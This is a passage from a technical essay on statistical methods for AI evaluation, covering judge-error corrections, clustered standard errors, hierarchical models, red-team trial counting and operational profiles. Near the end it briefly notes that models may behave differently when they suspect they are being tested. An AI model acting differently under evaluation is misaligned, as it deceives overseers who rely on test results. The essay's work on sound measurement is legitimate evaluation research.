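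In experiments, the bounds lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. One experiment estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments, and another how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. Dividing the outcomes into three groups by the judge's confidence and bounding the error rates in each group separately lowered the squared error by up to about 30% relative to the strongest competing method. The gains were largest when gold labels were scarce.

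A lower squared error does not ensure a valid interval. Suppose one estimator is unbiased with a standard error of 1 point, and another has a standard error of 0.8 points but is too low by 0.5 points on average. The second has an 11% lower mean squared error, because $0.8^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.89$. But the usual 95% interval computed from its standard error covers the true rate only 90% of the time, and its upper end is below the true rate 9% of the time instead of 2.5%.

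The bounds could cause this problem, since a 75% interval misses the judge's true error rate in roughly a quarter of samples. The theory also does not cover bounds estimated from the same gold labels that enter the likelihood, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The method therefore seems useful for comparing many models with few gold labels each, where a small bias does little harm. For a safety claim, an evaluator would first need evidence that the method's intervals keep their coverage at low failure rates.

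### Correcting the judge's rate

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical tests in 1978, also uses the judge's two error rates. Solving $p = f + (t-f)\theta$ for the failure rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes $p$ from the judge-only pool and estimates $t$ and $f$ from gold-labelled tasks. (The paper writes the formula with sensitivity and specificity, which are $t$ and $1-f$ when the judge looks for failures.) In the example, the estimate is again 3.0%. The paper's interval includes the uncertainty from both sets of tasks. To avoid understating the uncertainty from small samples, the calculation adds one artificial success and one artificial failure to the counts used to estimate each of $t$ and $f$.

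One simulation used a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, with 200 gold labels and 1,000 judge-only labels. Coverage was close to 95% at every accuracy from 0 to 100%. Intervals from the raw judge labels almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled.

The interval is valid but often wide. The method uses the gold labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy, and ignores the fact that 6 of the 200 labeled tasks failed. If the judge flags 503 of the 10,000 tasks, the corrected failure rate is 5.3%, whereas the empirical likelihood estimate was 3.8%. If the judge flags 350, the corrected rate has about 80% more variance than the plain average of the 200 gold labels, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that even untuned prediction-powered inference has a smaller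 large-sample variance than this correction.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction beats the gold labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and successes and the pool is unlimited, the judge must be about 85% accurate at a failure rate of 50%, and about 97% accurate at a failure rate of 3%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

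### How the gold-labelled outcomes were chosen

The correction can be worth using despite its variance, because the gold-labelled tasks do not need to have the same failure rate as the pool. An evaluator who samples 200 tasks at random finds only about six failures, too few to measure how often the judge misses one. The evaluator may therefore want to build a separate set in which half the tasks are failures.

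Suppose an evaluator does this for an agent that fails on 3% of tasks, using the judge from the example, which flags 67% of failures and 1.5% of successes. The correction still gives 3% on average. Prediction-powered inference gives about 19%, because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets. The empirical likelihood constraint gives about 28%. It lowers the share of flagged tasks to 3.5%, but a quarter of the tasks that the judge passes in the artificial set are failures, and the constraint barely changes that fraction.

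The correction assumes that the judge flags the same share of failures in the special set as in the log, and the same share of successes. This assumption does not hold if the evaluator fills the special set with clear-cut cases. If the judge flags only 0.5% of the easy successes in that set but 1.5% of the successes in the log, the corrected failure rate is about 4.5% instead of 3%. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the judge's error rates depend on features such as answer length.

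The methods therefore suit different ways of collecting gold labels.

| Method | How the gold-labelled tasks may be chosen | What must be true of the judge | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | At random from the same population as the pool | Nothing | Asymptotic |
| Wang and colleagues | At random from the same population as the pool | Nothing | Asymptotic |
| Gao and colleagues | At random, with known probabilities that may depend on the judges and on earlier results | Nothing | Guaranteed at every stopping time |
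| Shen and colleagues | At random from the same population as the pool | Its error rates lie within the bounds | Not proved for bounds estimated from the data |
| Lee and colleagues | With any mix of failures and successes | Its error rates are the same in both sets | Asymptotic |

An evaluator who can still decide which tasks to label should choose them at random and record each task's selection probability, which requires no assumption about the judge. The correction is more useful when the gold labels already exist and came from a set with a different failure rate. All five methods treat the gold labels as correct, so the human experts' errors carry over into the estimate.

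None of the methods works if people check only the tasks that the judge flags, which can easily happen when reviewers work through a queue of alerts. The judge then appears to flag 100% of both failures and successes, so the correction divides by zero. The constraint cannot be met either, because every gold-labelled task is flagged and no reweighting can lower the flagged share to 3.5%. In the example, reviewers would also never see the third of failures that the judge passed.

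## When evaluation items are not independent draws

Random labelling doesn't help if the tasks themselves are a poor sample. Nearly every interval so far has relied on outcomes being i.i.d. When outcomes are not independent, the usual interval is typically centred in the right place but too narrow. If they come from a different distribution than outcomes in real use, the interval is centred on the wrong rate, and adding more tasks of the same kind narrows it without correcting the centre.

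### Templates, passages and repeated runs

Most evaluations contain related items. An evaluator may create 200 items by filling each of 20 templates with ten sets of names and numbers, ask several questions about one passage, or run every prompt five times. Each group of related items is a cluster, and outcomes within a cluster tend to agree because the items share whatever makes them easy or hard.

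Suppose that 200 tasks come from 20 templates with ten variants each, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same template. At a failure rate of 3% and $\rho = 0.3$, an agent that fails on one variant has a 32% chance of failing on any other variant of that template. With clusters of size $m$, the variance of the observed failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big],$$

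because each outcome correlates with the $m-1$ others in its cluster. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Here it is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the 200 outcomes carry as much information as about 54 independent ones. A normal interval should be $\sqrt{3.7}$, or 1.9, times as wide as the i.i.d. formula makes it.

The same number of tasks can be worth much more or less, depending on how many templates they come from.

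| Templates | Variants of each | Tasks | Equivalent independent outcomes ($\rho = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 154 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |

Generating ten times as many variants of the same 20 templates adds the equivalent of only 11 independent outcomes. The equivalent number of independent outcomes cannot exceed $20/0.3$, about 67, however many variants the evaluator generates.

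Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the standard correction from the social sciences to language model evaluations. The clustered standard error does not require a value for $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(Y_{i} - \bar Y)\Big)^2.$$

The formula sums the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring, so deviations in the same direction add up and unrelated ones partly cancel. It is valid only if the clusters are independent of one another. Miller computed clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, and the squared ratio of the first to the second is the design effect.

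| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. In MGSM, each cluster is one problem in ten languages, and the ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 in the example.

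Clustering has a large effect in some later benchmarks and almost none in others. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) generates about 45 questions from each of its industrial maintenance rules. The correlation within a rule averages 0.90 across 30 models, so the whole benchmark provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions. When each rule counts as one observation, none of the differences between the closest top models is statistically significant. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that clustering by prompt hardly changes the standard errors for Chatbot Arena, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

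Repeated runs of one item also form a cluster. *GYROval* (2026) tests models on 225 short scenarios with 30 runs of each, at a setting that makes the answers almost deterministic. Counting the 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small. Similarly, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings of the same answer by the same AI judge are worth between one and two independent ratings.

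Repeated runs remove some noise if the evaluator first averages the runs of each item. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from zero to one. Running each question twice lowers the variance of the overall score by a third, but more runs can't lower it by more than two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Making the model deterministic doesn't help. In a true-or-false version of the example, the variance stays as high as with a single random run, and further runs can no longer reduce it.

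The unit of analysis also matters in red-teaming, where testers search for prompts that cause harmful behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run only one trial. Independent replication would require starting again with a different tester or random seed.

Kaur also examines a published result for Anthropic's Claude 2. The developer drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed reference. The exact confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response is more relevant to users, but the report does not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to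 1.2%.

### No failures in 20 templates

If the variants of a template always agree, 200 tasks without a failure amount to 20 successes. The one-sided 95% limit is then

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%,$$

compared with 1.5% for 200 independent tasks.

Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 20 failure-free templates and $\rho = 0.3$, this model gives a limit of 3.4%. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size at this correlation, 54, into the exact binomial formula, which would give 5.4%, because the design effect describes a variance and the formula requires an actual count of independent trials.

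Even that figure depends on the shape of the beta distribution. If the agent instead fails on about a third of the variants of some templates and never on the others, the same correlation gives a limit of 4.7%. If it always fails on a few templates and has a low, constant failure rate on the rest, the limit is 2.0%. A sample without failures can't distinguish between these cases or even yield an estimate of $\rho$, because all its outcomes are identical.

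The limit of 13.9% holds for any correlation $\rho$ within templates. If the overall failure rate is $p$, at least a share $p$ of templates must produce one or more failures among their ten variants, so 20 independent templates produce no failures with probability at most $(1-p)^{20}$. An evaluator who wants a limit below 13.9% needs outside evidence about $\rho$, for example from an earlier version of the agent that failed more often. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends treating the number of clusters as the main measure of sample size, since the correlation is rarely known precisely.

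### Empirical likelihood for clusters and blocks

Empirical likelihood can handle clusters by reweighting whole templates instead of single tasks. Let $T_c$ be the number of failures in cluster $c$ and $m_c$ its number of tasks. With $C$ clusters, the ratio for a failure rate $\mu$ is

$$R(\mu) = \max\Big\{\prod_{c=1}^{C} C w_c \;:\; w_c \ge 0,\ \sum_c w_c = 1,\ \sum_c w_c\,(T_c - \mu\, m_c) = 0\Big\}.$$

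The tasks within a cluster may depend on each other in any way, because the method uses only each cluster's totals. If the clusters are i.i.d., the usual chi-squared limit applies as the number of clusters grows. Known facts can be included as before, with one total per cluster for each fact. When all clusters have the same size, the method is ordinary empirical likelihood for the $C$ cluster averages.

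Suppose the six failures in the earlier sample of 200 tasks came from only two of the 20 templates, four from one and two from the other. The table compares the 95% intervals when the unit of analysis is the task and when it is the template.

| Method | 200 independent tasks | 20 independent templates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6% to 5.4% | −1.2% to 7.2% |
| Empirical likelihood, sample-only support | 1.2% to 6.0% | 0.5% to 9.1% |
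| Empirical likelihood, known range | 1.2% to 6.0% | 0.5% to 12.4% |
| Gaffke | 1.1% to 6.4% | 0.4% to 19.8% |

The company with the 6% limit would now reject the agent under every method. The choice of support matters again because the sample no longer contains the worst possible outcome. For separate tasks, that outcome was a single failure, but for templates it is one on which the agent always fails, and the highest failure rate observed on any template is 40%. Gaffke's interval is so wide because its guarantee must hold even if some templates always fail and the sample of 20 missed them.

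The accuracy of the chi-squared cut-off depends on the number of templates (20), not the number of tasks (200). Coverage fell short in Owen's simulation with 20 skewed observations, and the averages of 20 templates with rare failures can be even more skewed. In the extreme case where all variants of a template give the same result and the agent fails on 3% of templates, 54% of samples of 20 templates contain no failures. For those samples, the interval with sample-only support is the single point 0.

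Outcomes can also depend on each other without forming obvious groups. Requests to a deployed agent arrive in sequence, and an outage or a faulty update can cause a run of failures. Kitamura (1997), in *Empirical Likelihood Methods with Weakly Dependent Processes*, noted that ordinary empirical likelihood fails for such data and proposed a blockwise version. In the simplest version, the evaluator cuts the sequence into blocks of consecutive outcomes, averages each block and reweights the averages. The method requires outcomes far apart in the sequence to be nearly independent.

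Short blocks split up runs of failures, which leaves neighbouring blocks dependent. Long blocks avoid this, but 200 outcomes make only four blocks of 50. Zhang and Shao, in *Fixed-b asymptotics for blockwise empirical likelihood*, replace the chi-squared cut-off with one from a different limiting distribution, which approximates finite samples better. Averaging also narrows the convex hull, as it did with the templates, from 0–1 to 0–0.4. *Adjusted Blockwise Empirical Likelihood Ratio* (2019) addresses the resulting convex hull problem.

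### Hierarchical models

Another approach models the differences between clusters directly. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In such a model, each template has its own failure rate on the log-odds scale, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the data help determine. A template with few outcomes gets an estimate between its own average and the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling. The model can have several levels, such as runs within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within domains.

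Luettgau and colleagues criticise Miller's approach for relying on large samples. A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so an evaluator may have fewer than 20 outcomes per group. Hierarchical models still give an estimate with so few outcomes because they use information from other groups. They can also combine partial pooling with a distribution that allows extra variation. AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the framework, reports that a beta-binomial model fitted results on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, better than a binomial one. Agents solved many GAIA tasks either always or never. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* also found more variation between repeated evaluations than a binomial model predicts.

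The drawback is that the results depend on the assumed distribution and the prior. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that gives the standard deviation between domains only about a 5% chance of exceeding 0.2 on the log-odds scale. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions right, a difference of 1.8 on that scale. The data outweighed the prior because there were thousands of questions, but with only 20, the same prior could pull the two estimates much closer together.

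*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Both were used to estimate how much extra reasoning helped an agent, and the bootstrap's estimates shifted four times as much as the hierarchical models' when the amount of data changed. But partial pooling stabilises estimates whether or not they are correct, so this is not evidence about coverage. I would not replace a guaranteed bound on a failure rate with a credible interval for stability alone.

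### Items that come from the wrong distribution

No formula based on the outcomes alone can correct for the way an evaluator selected the items.

Many evaluators deliberately look for hard items. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It was wrong on 11% of 50,000 reviews. Random samples of 200 contained about 22 errors, while samples that favoured reviews on which the model was less confident contained about 79, a raw error rate of 39%. Asgari and colleagues could correct for the selection because they knew each review's probability of entering the sample, which an evaluator who picks hard prompts by intuition does not know.

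Filtering can also make a test too easy. Kaur describes a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, whose creators removed questions with highly sensitive keywords so that commercial interfaces would not block them. Results on the remaining 2,100 questions are not direct evidence of the failure rate on the removed ones.

Items that leak into a model's training data no longer represent new tasks. Suppose 100 of the 200 tasks leaked and the agent has memorised their solutions. All six failures then occurred on the other 100 tasks, so the empirical likelihood interval for the failure rate on new tasks is 2.4% to 11.8%, instead of the 1.2% to 6.0% calculated from all 200. To prevent such leaks, the US standards agency NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program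 to Benchmark Performance*.

Reusing a test while tuning a system has a similar effect even if the model never trains on the items. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of an agent on the same 200 tasks and keeps the one with the fewest failures. If every version has a true failure rate of 3%, a single version has a 1.6% chance of failing at most once, which would put the upper end of its exact interval below 3%. The best of 20 versions has a 28% chance of failing at most once if the versions fail independently, and a lower chance if they tend to fail on the same tasks. The team can avoid the problem by testing the chosen version on new tasks.

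### The operational profile

Software engineers have long dealt with the difference between testing and use, mainly through the operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system receives in actual use. The same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another, so a failure rate has no definite value until someone states the profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the operational profile to language models.

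Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, failed on 53% of coding questions and 16% of reasoning questions. The benchmarks contained 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions, so it failed on 22% overall. Luettgau and colleagues' model gives the two domains equal influence, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 35%. If users' questions resembled those in the benchmarks, a user with 90% coding questions would see a failure rate of 49%, and one with 10% would see 20%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that neither Miller nor HiBayES explicitly specifies a profile.

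The most direct solution is to draw test items at random from logged requests, as in the example with 200 tasks from an agent's log. Asgari and colleagues call this operational testing. It requires access to real requests, and its results describe only the period that the log covers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. In a long conversation or an agent's workflow, earlier outputs affect later ones, so the whole session may be a better unit than the single request.

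Prompts in public safety benchmarks can differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

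### What reweighting can repair

An evaluator who knows the operational profile can use its shares as moment constraints, as with the share of coding tasks. In the earlier sample, the agent failed on 10% of coding tasks and 0.67% of others. If coding makes up 40% of real use, the reweighted failure rate is

$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 0.67\% = 4.4\%.$$

This is correct only if the failure rate within each category is the same in real use as in the test. Suppose users' coding requests involve larger programs than the test tasks, and the agent fails on 20% of those requests. The true overall rate is then 8.4%, but the constraint does not show this because it concerns only the categories' shares. Finer categories can help, for example by separating short programs from long ones, but each category then has fewer tasks.

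Reweighting also cannot correct for a category missing from the test. If 10% of real requests are of a kind that the test lacks, and the rest fail at a rate of 4.4%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 14.0%. Kaur shows more generally that without an assumption linking the test to use, a test without failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use. All the failures could occur on requests that are very rare in the test but make up almost all of real use.

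An evaluator can state the assumed link between failure rates in the test and in use, and report how the result depends on it. For instance, if no category fails more than twice as often in use as in the test, the estimate of 4.4% could rise to at most 8.8%. The factor of two has to be based on evidence from outside the test, such as earlier comparisons between test results and reported incidents. It also has to account for the fact that models may behave differently when they suspect a test, a concern that bears on the evidence in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

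### Intervals for a fixed benchmark

An interval from an unrepresentative benchmark can still be meaningful. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. Both are legitimate quantities, but they have different intervals.

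For a fixed list of questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. If the system always gives the same answers, one run determines its failure rate on the list exactly. If its answers vary, that variation is the only source of uncertainty, and each repeated run adds evidence. In Miller's example, the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 200 such questions and ten runs of each, the 95% margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for the fixed list and 4.4 points for the population of similar questions. More runs would shrink the first margin towards zero, but the second only towards 4.0 points.

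The same choice arises with templates. For the sample with six failures in two of 20 templates, the normal margin is about 2 percentage points for a claim about new variants of these 20 templates, and 4.2 points for a claim about new templates from the same source. When a program fills templates at random, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, it defines the population of variants exactly, so an interval for that population needs no assumption about real users.

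An interval for a fixed benchmark is often right for checking whether an update has made a system worse on the same tasks. A claim that the system is safe to deploy concerns a wider population, and the interval has to be labelled with that population, such as "new variants of these 20 templates" or "coding requests logged in January". Developers rarely give enough information to tell which population an interval covers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about advanced models and found only one harmful-behaviour result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the outcomes depended on each other.
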